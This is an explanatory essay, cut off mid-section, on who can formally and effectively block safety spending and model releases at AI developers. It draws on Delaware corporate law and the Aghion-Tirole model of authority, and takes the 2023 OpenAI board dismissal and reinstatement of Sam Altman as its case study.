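# Who can actually block spending and releases at AI developers: formal authority and effective veto

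## What is the difference between having authority over safety spending and being able to block it?

Like other companies, AI developers have directors, executives, shareholders and lenders. Some also have a nonprofit parent, a trust that elects directors, or a committee that reviews safety, which few other companies have. Law and contract give these bodies rights over what the company builds, releases and pays for. But having those rights may not be enough to decide the outcome, because the people who hold them often depend on others for information, money, staff or machines.

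Suppose a developer's new model fails an internal safety test, and somebody must decide whether to release it anyway. The safety staff who ran the test report the failure. They can refuse to sign off, resign or go public, but they seldom make the final decision. The chief executive usually does, using powers delegated by the board of directors, which can overrule or replace the chief executive. A shareholder with most of the votes cannot order the release but can replace directors who refuse it. A funder can withhold the next round of money. The supplier of computing power owns the machines on which customers would use the model. A regulator can forbid the release if a statute gives it that power. Otherwise, it can only ask the developer not to release the model.

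*Formal authority* is the legal or contractual right to make or forbid a decision. An *effective veto* is the ability to stop a decision and keep it stopped, with or without a formal right to do so. Suppose a board halts a release, then gives way within days because half the engineers have threatened to leave. The board had formal authority but no effective veto, and the engineers blocked the halt without any formal right to decide. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole use the term *real authority* for effective control over a decision, whoever holds the formal right. An effective veto is also a narrow power, since someone who can keep a model off the market may still be unable to get another tester hired.

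*Safety-relevant investment* means the money, staff and computing power that go to safety research, testing, monitoring and security. It also includes the capability spending whose size and pace determine how much safety work the company needs. If a testing team can properly examine two models a year and the company starts to produce six, the team's coverage falls by two thirds even if its budget stays the same. People can also block safety spending itself. For example, a board may approve a large sum for safety research, but the manager who schedules computing time may keep putting the safety team at the back of the queue.

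### Four separate decisions

Talk of "control over AI spending" tends to run four decisions together. They fall at different times, and different people usually make them.

The *annual budget* sets how much money goes to machines, salaries and research. Management drafts it and the board approves it. By then, part of it is hard to change because the company has already signed contracts, especially for computing power, that are expensive to cancel.

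The next step is the *division of computing power*. Managers split the machine time bought with the budget among the teams training the next model, the teams serving customers and the safety researchers. They can change the split from week to week without submitting a paper to the board. A safety team with plenty of money for salaries but few chips cannot run its larger experiments.

*Starting or continuing a training run* commits a large block of machines to producing one model, often for weeks or months. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards required before further training or release. Frameworks that cover training can require a check partway through a run.

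The *release* comes last. It can be partial, to a few chosen customers, or general.

A right over one of these decisions gives no right over the others. Suppose a committee has an unqualified power to halt releases. By the time it meets to consider a model, the directors approved the budget a year ago, research managers have allocated the chips, and the training run is over. If the committee refuses the release, the model still exists, and employees can keep using it inside the company unless the committee's mandate covers internal use. The model's successor may already be in training. The committee also can't move money to the testers, even if a fault was found late because there were too few of them. An investor with a right to approve the budget can refuse to pay for a new data center, but once the investor has approved it, they have no vote on which models the company trains there or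 what it does with them.

The four decisions do affect one another through cost. The later someone uses a right to refuse, the more people have a reason to fight it. A refusal at the budget stage leaves money unspent, but by the release stage the developer has already paid for a finished product and customers are waiting for it.

### What boards decide and what shareholders decide

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law has no separate rule for any of the four decisions about budgets, chips, training runs and releases. They all fall within the "business and affairs" of the corporation, which the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* says the board manages or directs unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. The board can make these decisions or delegate them, and anyone else's right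 over one of them must come from the charter, the bylaws, a board resolution, a contract or some other law.

A board committee has only the board powers that the bylaws or a board resolution give it, and it cannot change the bylaws. A safety committee can therefore halt a release only if its written mandate allows it to, and if that mandate rests on a resolution alone, a later board majority can ordinarily rewrite it. The same statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees whose competence they reasonably trust. So a director who votes for release based on management's summary of the tests will usually be legally protected, even if the full results would have changed the vote.

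Shareholders have no right to manage a company's daily operations, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook. They elect directors and vote on a short list of fundamental changes. Under the Delaware Code, these include mergers, sales of substantially all the company's assets, and changes to the charter. The board must first adopt a resolution proposing any charter change, so shareholders cannot add a safety rule to the charter by themselves.

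Unless the charter provides otherwise, the Delaware Code lets a board pledge the company's assets as security for a loan without shareholder approval. A board could pledge data centers to pay for the next generation of models, and if the company defaulted, the lender could sell them, again without a shareholder vote.

Shareholders exert control mainly by electing directors. Directors normally face election at an annual meeting, where the candidates with the most votes win, so a director can take a seat without a majority, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216*. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove directors with or without cause. But if the charter splits the board into three groups with staggered terms, shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise, and a new majority holder may need two annual meetings to replace most of the board.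 These methods are too slow to stop a release planned for next week, unless the directors give in to the threat of being replaced.

### Share classes, consent rights and nonprofit parents

Each share carries one vote by default, but the charter can give some shares many votes and others none. If a founder owns 10 of every 100 shares and each carries ten votes, while the other 90 carry one vote each, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%.

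A charter can also let one class of shares elect particular directors. Under the Delaware Code, only that class can then vote to remove those directors without cause, and it must approve any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. These shares can carry almost no claim on profits. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes one such class, drawing on the work of Morley, Berger and Simmerman as Anthropic's outside counsel.

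Under Delaware's conflict-of-interest rules, a stockholder can count as controlling a company without holding a majority of the votes. The Delaware Code requires at least a third of the votes and power over management, which together must give the stockholder as much power as a majority would. The legislature wrote this test to address self-dealing, not AI safety, but it shows how a chief executive with 35% of the votes may control a company in practice.

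Investors can also get rights by contract. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, a class with extra financial and voting privileges. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how investors who control a startup's board can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers and the approval of the budget. Investors' directors may also hold individual approval rights, which often cover the annual budget, spending outside it, borrowing and material contracts, according to Angel Capital Association's *Angel Fundamentals*. That is a real right over the first of the four decisions, and through material contracts it may extend to buying computing power. Under NVCA's *Management Rights*, a 2020 model letter from the American venture capital trade association, an investor without a board seat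 has a weaker right to consult with and advise management on its annual operating plans, but management doesn't have to follow the advice.

These documents describe ordinary startups, and a company raising billions will negotiate its own terms. Investors' contractual rights, including any requirement for their directors' approval, also typically end when the company lists on a stock exchange, according to Nixon Peabody's *NVCA Investor Rights Agreement*.

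Until recently, it was unclear how far such contracts could restrict a board. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled against parts of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, reasoning that the statute giving management to the board prevails over market practice. The legislature responded by adding a provision to the Delaware Code that lets a company promise its shareholders, by contract, not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of a named person or body. In January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the court did so because the challenge came too late. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026)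 reports that the plaintiff had waited nearly ten years and that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid.

An investor would now rely on the statute rather than the ruling. In principle, a developer could promise an investor not to start any training run above a given size without the investor's consent. The promise would have to be consistent with the charter and the rest of Delaware law. If the developer broke it, the remedy would depend on the law governing the contract, and damages awarded a year later would not have stopped the run.

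A nonprofit parent's power comes mostly from the shares it owns. A corporation can vote its stock in another company like any other shareholder, so a nonprofit with most of the votes in a for-profit company chooses that company's directors. It is hard for investors to take over the nonprofit itself, because it has no shareholders and by default a majority of its governing body can amend its charter without anyone else's approval. But to halt a release directly, as OpenAI's nonprofit can through a committee of its board, the parent needs a separate written right to do so. With its votes alone, it can only replace the subsidiary's directors and hope that the new ones refuse the release.

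### What a public benefit corporation adds

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must, under the Delaware Code, balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit that the charter names. For an AI developer, that benefit might be the safe development of the technology.

The duty is easy to satisfy. A director meets it if the decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that withheld the failed model and lost a year's revenue would very likely meet this standard, and in many cases so would a board that read the test report, judged the risk tolerable and released the model. PBC status protects directors who choose caution at the shareholders' expense, but it does not require them to. Unless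 the charter is stricter, a director who gets the balance wrong but has no conflict of interest has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of personal liability.

Only shareholders can enforce these provisions. Directors owe no duty under them to the people the public benefit is meant to serve, so someone harmed by the model could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, though that person might have other claims against the company. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. For a company worth $500 billion, listing therefore cuts the stake needed from $10 billion to $2 million, or 0.0004% of the shares. Far more shareholders could then sue, but courts would still judge the directors by the same lenient test.

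Shareholders also receive a statement at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and standards used in the statement, and the company need not publish it unless its charter or bylaws require it. A shareholder deciding whether to sue over the release of a failed model might have little other information.

The table gives the usual position for each of the four decisions; individual companies depart from it.

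| Decision | Usual formal decider | Who can obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | The board, on a plan from the chief executive; sometimes investors' directors must also approve | Funders who withhold new money; suppliers and lenders whose signed contracts rule out cuts |
| Division of computing power | The chief executive or head of research, under delegated power | Managers who schedule the machines; suppliers who deliver late |
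| Start or continuation of a training run | The chief executive or head of research; the board if the company's own rules require it | Engineers who operate the run; safety staff whose tests must come first; the owner of the data center |
| Release | The chief executive, subject to the board and to any committee with a written right to halt | Safety staff who refuse to sign off; the cloud supplier; a regulator with statutory power |

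## Why does the right to decide often fail to decide the outcome?

A board with the right to reject a plan usually knows less about it than the managers who wrote it. If the board trusts the managers reasonably well, its best option may be to accept the plan, in which case the managers have made the decision. *Rubber-stamping* means approval by a body that has the right to refuse but lacks the information to judge. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a mathematical model of when a sensible body would do this.

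### A model of rubber-stamping

In the model, a principal (a board, for example) and an agent (the managers) can carry out one project or none. There are at least three projects, which look alike until somebody investigates. At an AI developer, they might be plans for launching a model with different safeguards. Doing nothing is worth zero to both sides. For each side, at least one project is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random.

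The principal's favorite project brings it a profit B, and the agent's favorite brings the agent a private benefit b, such as a better career. Two congruence parameters, α and β, measure how far their interests overlap. The principal expects αB from the agent's favorite, and the agent expects βb from the principal's. Both parameters are above 0 and at most 1, and when both are 1, each side expects as much from the other's favorite as from its own. In the simplest version, α and β both equal the probability that the two sides prefer the same project.

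The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Otherwise, each learns nothing. Each sets their own probability by choosing how hard to investigate. This costs the principal g(E) and the agent h(e), and both costs rise more steeply as the probabilities increase. The agent earns a fixed wage, so the principal cannot use a bonus to get better proposals.

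When the principal keeps the formal right to decide and knows the options, it picks its favorite, whatever the agent has proposed. If only the agent knows the options, the agent proposes its own favorite. The principal accepts because the proposal is worth αB to it on average and any other choice would be a guess, so the agent has real authority. If neither knows the options, nothing goes ahead. When the principal delegates the formal right, an agent that knows the options picks its own favorite and the principal cannot overrule it. The principal's knowledge then matters only when the agent has none.

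| | Principal keeps the formal right | Principal delegates it to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's payoff | EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E) | eαB + (1 − e)EB − g(E) |
| Agent's payoff | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − h(e) | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − h(e) |
| Principal's first-order condition | (1 − αe)B = g′(E) | (1 − e)B = g′(E) |
| Agent's first-order condition | (1 − E)b = h′(e) | (1 − βE)b = h′(e) |

Under the first-order conditions, each side investigates until learning a little more is no longer worth the effort. A principal with the formal right gains B by knowing the options, but gives up the eαB it could have expected from relying on the agent. It therefore investigates less when it trusts the agent and when the agent is diligent. The agent benefits from what it knows only if the principal knows nothing, so close supervision discourages the agent from investigating. Under delegation, the agent investigates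 more because nobody can overrule it, and the principal investigates less.

### A worked example

Suppose B and b both equal 1, α is 0.8, and the costs are E² for the principal and e²/2 for the agent. If the principal keeps the formal right to decide, the conditions become 1 − 0.8e = 2E and 1 − E = e, so E = 1/6 and e = 5/6. The principal decides in about 17% of cases, while the agent decides in about 69% despite having no formal right. In the other 14%, neither side knows the options.

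If the principal now hires staff who cut its cost of investigating to 0.75E², its share of the decisions rises to about 29% and the agent's falls to 51%. But the principal's payoff drops from 0.69 to 0.63, because the agent expects more interference and investigates less, which leaves neither side knowing the options in 20% of cases. Aghion and Tirole conclude that lower information costs can leave a principal better or worse off. A board whose main aim is to prevent bad releases may accept the lower payoff, since nothing goes ahead when neither side knows the options.

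The agent can also affect how much the principal learns. Making the principal's investigation slightly easier benefits the agent only if β is greater than e, meaning that the agent would do fairly well under the principal's own choice. In the example, with β at 0.5, the agent's payoff falls from 0.43 to 0.40 when investigating becomes easier for the principal. Managers in that position would rather withhold the test data that would let the board check their plan quickly.

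### What gives subordinates more real authority

Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority to subordinates while the principal keeps the formal right to decide. One is overload. Suppose the principal in the example supervises two such agents, splits its attention equally between them, and bears a burden that depends on its total effort. It then decides only about 6% of each agent's cases. Urgency has a similar effect, because checking delays the project and is worth less when the project has less time to earn money. Directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to accept the annual report as it stands. An agent may therefore submit a proposal late if the principal would dislike it, although a wary principal may treat the lateness as a warning.

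Paying the agent a share of the profit also increases the agent's real authority, because the agent works harder to find a project and the principal has less to gain from checking it. When there are several principals, each may leave the checking to the others, and an agent can sometimes play them off against each other. Requiring all of them to agree before intervening makes intervention harder still, but if each can veto alone, disagreement makes a veto more likely.

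A superior who will deal with many subordinates may want a reputation for letting small matters go, so that they keep bringing proposals. The superior may then step in only when a proposal would cause a loss. Choosing not to overrule a proposal differs from rubber-stamping it, because the superior knows enough to overrule it.

### When a bad approval causes a loss

In the worked example, the principal would do better still by giving up the formal right. The agent would then investigate fully and the principal not at all, and the principal's payoff would be 0.80. (Aghion and Tirole's own cost functions rule out complete certainty, but the simpler ones used here allow it.) This result assumes that an accepted proposal can never give the principal a negative payoff, an assumption that doesn't suit AI releases.

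The following calculation extends Aghion and Tirole's model and is not in their paper, which mentions loss-making projects only briefly. Suppose the agent's proposal is good with probability α and bad with probability 1 − α. The principal gains B from accepting a good proposal and loses L from accepting a bad one. Accepting the proposal unseen is worth αB − (1 − α)L on average, and refusing it is worth zero. A principal who has not examined the proposal should therefore refuse it when (1 − α)L is greater than αB. With B = 1 and α = 0.9, the threshold is L = 9. So a board that expects its managers to be right nine times out of ten should still refuse an unexamined release if the loss from a bad one would be more than nine times the gain from a good one.

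In principle, a board that does this sum will reach the same answer whether a release needs its approval or goes ahead unless it objects. But when boards run out of time, fail to meet or never hear of the problem, the default determines the outcome. With α at 0.9 and L at 20, letting a proposal through by default leaves the principal worse off by 1.1 on average. With L at 2, blocking it by default forgoes an average gain of 0.7. A default of refusal therefore makes sense where the possible harm is large compared with the profit, but it blocks good projects where the harm is small.

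The default also determines who must produce the evidence. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the agent's possible projects would cause a loss and the agent can prove which one. An uninformed principal can then withhold approval until the agent shows that the proposed project isn't the harmful one. A committee that can only object to a launch already under way must find the evidence itself and bear the cost of stopping. Aghion and Tirole call this kind of arrangement contingent delegation. The agent starts without asking, and the principal steps in only if the stakes exceed the cost of reversal. Once a developer has signed up customers, that cost can be high enough that even a fairly bad release isn't stopped.

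### Proposing, approving and owning

The model covers a single decision made at one moment. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the results. They call initiation and implementation *decision management*, and ratification and monitoring *decision control*. They argue that when decision makers do not bear most of the financial consequences, as in large companies and nonprofits, organizations survive by separating decision management from decision control, with a board at the top of the control side.

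A body that has only decision control must choose from what the managers bring it, which is often a single plan. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. The boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues discussed, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. Such a board can accept or reject a launch in March, but it will seldom have a worked-out plan for launching in June after three more months of testing.

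Fama and Jensen think an effective board needs information from lower-level managers about how the top managers are doing, as well as the power to say no. They also expect that top managers, especially those on the board, can lose their jobs only with the board's consent, because otherwise a chief executive could punish them for speaking up. The stock market and the threat of a takeover also put pressure on managers who neglect the shareholders, but neither helps much with safety unless neglecting it also lowers the share price.

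Written rights also leave gaps, because nobody can list every future decision in a contract. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) uses the term *residual rights of control* for the right to decide everything about an asset that its owner has not explicitly given away. In its example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies. If the publisher later wants another print run that the contract doesn't cover, the printer decides whether to do it, because the printer owns the press. Since the printer is free to refuse, it can charge more for the extra run.

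If a safety committee's written right covers only public releases, the board and the executives it has put in charge still decide whether and how to use a model inside the company. Likewise, a cloud company that rents out machines keeps every right over them that the rental contract doesn't give to the developer.

### Four conditions for an effective veto

These theories together imply four conditions that a veto must meet to be effective.

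The holder needs *timely information*, enough to judge the proposal while a refusal can still work. A committee that receives a two-page summary the evening before a launch is in the same position as the uninformed principal. If all its information comes from management, that information may also be selective. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* cites research showing that managers can control information in ways that reduce directors' open dissent. A committee with its own technical staff depends less on management, so it matters how many such staff are available to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the nonprofit board committee that can halt releases.

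The veto must also have enough *scope* to cover the decision and the obvious ways around it, such as releasing the same model under another name or giving it to a few large customers first. People without a formal right can have scope too, if the project needs something they control. Engineers can block a training run that nobody else knows how to operate, but they have little control over a finished model that a cloud supplier can run without them.

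*Independence* means that the holder is willing to refuse when the evidence calls for it. This is hard for someone whose income or position depends on approval. It is also hard for someone who will bear none of the harm, since L is then small for them and almost any proposal looks worth accepting. But independence can make information harder to get, because the people who know most about an AI model usually work for the company. In Fluck and Khanna's (2008) model, captive boards that rubber-stamp can produce more value for shareholders than independent ones, because information is hard to gather and share. This does not show that captive boards are better at preventing harm to other people, but it does suggest that replacing insiders with outsiders will achieve little if the outsiders have no sources of their own.

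Finally, the veto has to *survive retaliation*. The people who lose may try to replace the holder, rewrite the committee's mandate, withdraw money or resign together. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in 2023 after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. A director who expects the retaliation to succeed may not refuse in the first place.

Evidence is mixed on what happens to directors who dissent. According to *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards*, other members of the corporate elite can punish directors who introduce conflict, which encourages directors to go along with management. However, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2014) found in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* that Chinese directors who dissented eventually received more offers of directorships and faced a lower risk of sanctions from regulators. Such rewards may make directors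 more willing to dissent, but they arrive too late to protect a refusal if the chief executive can find a new majority within a week.

### What an unused veto can mean

Suppose a safety committee has approved every model it has considered for three years. It may be rubber-stamping them. Or managers may know what the committee would refuse, and fix or drop those models before it meets. The voting record would look the same in both cases.

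Even a principal with considerable real authority rarely overrules its agent. In the worked example, the principal decides in 17% of cases but reverses the agent's choice in only about 3%. A reversal requires that the principal knows the options (1/6), the agent knows them too (5/6), and the two want different projects (0.2). The figure falls further if the agent learns to stop proposing what the principal would reject. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts overrulings must correct for this self-censorship.

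The Israeli minutes show that counting votes can miss much of what boards do. The boards disagreed with the chief executive in only 3.3% of votes, but in 63% of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative or voted against the chief executive. Four chief executives left during the study, and in at least two cases the board had clearly forced them out, though public sources did not reveal this. These were partly state-owned companies in one country, so boards elsewhere may not be as active. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach note that interview studies, mostly of listed American companies, describe similar behavior.

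Threats are just as hard to interpret. Guenther and Kernell, in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, counted 186 bills that reached the US president after a veto threat. The president signed 133 of them. Congress may have changed those bills to meet the president's objections, or the president may have backed down. To tell which, one would have to compare the version of each bill that drew the threat with the version the president signed.

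Congress seldom held hearings on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, and many observers concluded that the agency did as it liked. In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran argued that an agency that feared its overseers would also give them little reason for hearings. To separate the two explanations, they tested whether the FTC's work followed its overseers' preferences, which they measured with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group. Between 1964 and 1976, when the Senate subcommittee overseeing the FTC had higher ratings, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer lending law and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses.

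The subcommittee's membership then changed almost completely after the 1976 election, and its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979. In 1979 the Senate held hearings critical of the FTC, and Congress began to halt some of the agency's best-known projects. Weingast and Moran argue that the agency had been following its old overseers and could not change direction fast enough for the new ones.

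Their conclusion is open to dispute. *Moe: Congressional Controls of the Bureaucracy*, a set of online notes on an article by the political scientist Terry Moe, reports that he attacked both the reasoning and the FTC evidence. He objected, among other things, that such theories assume Congress has control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. The match between ratings and cases may also have arisen because the agency and the senators were responding to the same public mood.

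At an AI developer, the best evidence that the safety committee has a working veto would be a proposal that changed because of the committee. For example, an early launch plan might lack a safeguard that appears in the final version, with a dated objection from the committee in between. Withdrawn proposals and requests for further tests would also be evidence, as would a shift in what managers propose after the committee's membership changes, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. Aghion and Tirole add that a simpler sign is whom people inside the organization try to win over. If managers preparing a launch spend weeks persuading the chief executive and never speak to the safety committee, they probably don't expect it to refuse.

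## What happened when OpenAI's board used its formal power in 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had approved the dismissal were giving up their seats. The directors had the legal right to refuse, and no court or regulator had ordered either change.

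### The right to dismiss

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board governed both until OpenAI reorganized again in 2025. OpenAI (2023) said in announcing Sam Altman's dismissal that the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level) benefits all of humanity. The independent directors owned no equity in OpenAI.

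Investors in the for-profit arm could neither elect nor remove the nonprofit's directors, who owed their duty to the mission and not to the investors' returns. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among such a board's most important responsibilities, and that it may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. The case was *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Musk's side paid Schizer for his testimony (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but a review that OpenAI commissioned also concluded that the board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman.

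Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair), and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independents approved the dismissal. Brockman was not at the meeting, according to Fan and Nguyen. If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three.

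In sworn evidence from October 2025, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. The board had the legal right to remove Altman throughout that year but lacked the votes. Sutskever said removal became feasible only after several directors had left and the majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman.

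### The case against Altman

Toner and McCauley testified that directors could not rely on Altman to keep them informed. They learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to depositions that the technology news site GeekWire read in the court filings. Altman answered that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release itself. Toner said the dismissal had no single cause. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, in testimony quoted in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

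The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

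Part of the memo concerned a claim that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed an internal safety review. Under questioning, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He had believed Murati and had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He also could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview the other people the memo named as witnesses.

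### Five days in November

The board told Murati on Thursday night that she would become interim chief executive. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI. The board's public statement said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned from the company that day, as did the head of research and a handful of other researchers.

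Nadella was texting Altman before eight on Saturday morning. By that evening Microsoft had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever testified that the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a proposal to merge the two companies and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He opposed it, and he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first.

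On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Murati had used her two days in the post to campaign for Altman's return, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues, and assured customers that its partnership with OpenAI would continue.

In an open letter to the board on Monday, OpenAI's employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman, appointed two new lead independent directors, and then resigned themselves. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who wanted one. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, counted nearly 600 signatures when the letter first became public. Fan and Nguyen give a later count of nearly 670 out of 700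 employees, or about 95%. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who was a member of the board.

The two sides settled on Tuesday night. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman also had to face an internal investigation (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). The employees had wanted the whole board gone, so the old directors did win some concessions. Altman's exclusion from the board lasted only until the following March.

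### Rights and threats

| Actor | Formal right over the dismissal | What it could threaten |
|---|---|---|
| The four directors | Full right to dismiss and appoint the chief executive | To hold out, even if the company emptied |
| Altman and Brockman | One vote each out of six until November 17, then none | To take the staff to Microsoft or start a rival |
| Murati and Shear, as interim chief executives | None; they served at the board's pleasure | To resign or side with Altman |
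| Microsoft | None; it had no board seat | To hire Altman and the staff |
| Other investors | None | To withhold new money |
| Employees | None, apart from Sutskever's vote as a director | To resign together |

The employees' threat to resign was serious because Microsoft had reduced what they would lose by leaving. Someone who resigned from OpenAI would ordinarily have lost any unvested shares. Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, which was enough to match pay and unvested equity. Nadella confirmed the figure in his deposition. Press reports at the time said that employees were also waiting to sell some of their shares in a planned sale, which Altman's dismissal had put in doubt. Employees therefore had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman, though the signatures do not show which mattered more. Sutskever testified that he was not worried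 about his own equity.

Nadella said at the trial that he made the offer defensively, because he feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He may well have preferred that everyone stay at OpenAI, but his offer still gave the employees more leverage.

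The directors could also threaten to let OpenAI collapse. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever recalled it, Toner replied that destruction would be consistent with the mission. The threat was credible because the board had no duty to investors, though Sutskever did not agree with Toner, at least not in those circumstances. Microsoft's offer removed most of the threat's force. If the directors had held out, OpenAI's staff would have carried on the same work inside Microsoft, where the directors had no authority, and the directors would have kept control of an organization with few people left.

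Microsoft also had a say in who replaced them. On Tuesday Altman texted its executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who became a director in March 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his views, as GeekWire reported from the trial.

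### What is sworn and what is only reported

Much of this account rests on court exhibits and sworn testimony, which are not neutral. GeekWire read filings that Musk's lawyers had selected to support his case, and Microsoft was a defendant. Sutskever estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Altman denied under oath that he was dishonest. Some of the testimony is also second-hand. McCauley said the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to denounce "an evil coup", which is evidence of what the directors heard but not that the calls took place.

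The court never decided whose version was right, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

Other details come only from the press. Fan and Nguyen, for example, cite reports that the directors already wanted Altman back on Saturday, under pressure from investors and employees. Later testimony lends support to a March 2024 report by Isaac (2024), a *New York Times* journalist, that Murati had taken concerns about Altman to the board in the weeks before the dismissal. Sutskever's deposition shows that she supplied most of the evidence in his memo. In recorded testimony heard by jurors in 2026, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person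 "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine Altman's dismissal. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024, along with the board's unanimous endorsement of Altman and Brockman. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the settlement, so its conclusions in Altman's favor call for caution.

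### Did Microsoft and the employees hold the real veto?

The simplest reading of the five days is that Microsoft and OpenAI's employees held an effective veto over the choice of chief executive and the board did not. Microsoft and the employees clearly met two of the four conditions for an effective veto. They had scope, since OpenAI could not run without its engineers or Microsoft's machines. They could also survive retaliation, because the board could hardly dismiss 670 people who were already threatening to leave.

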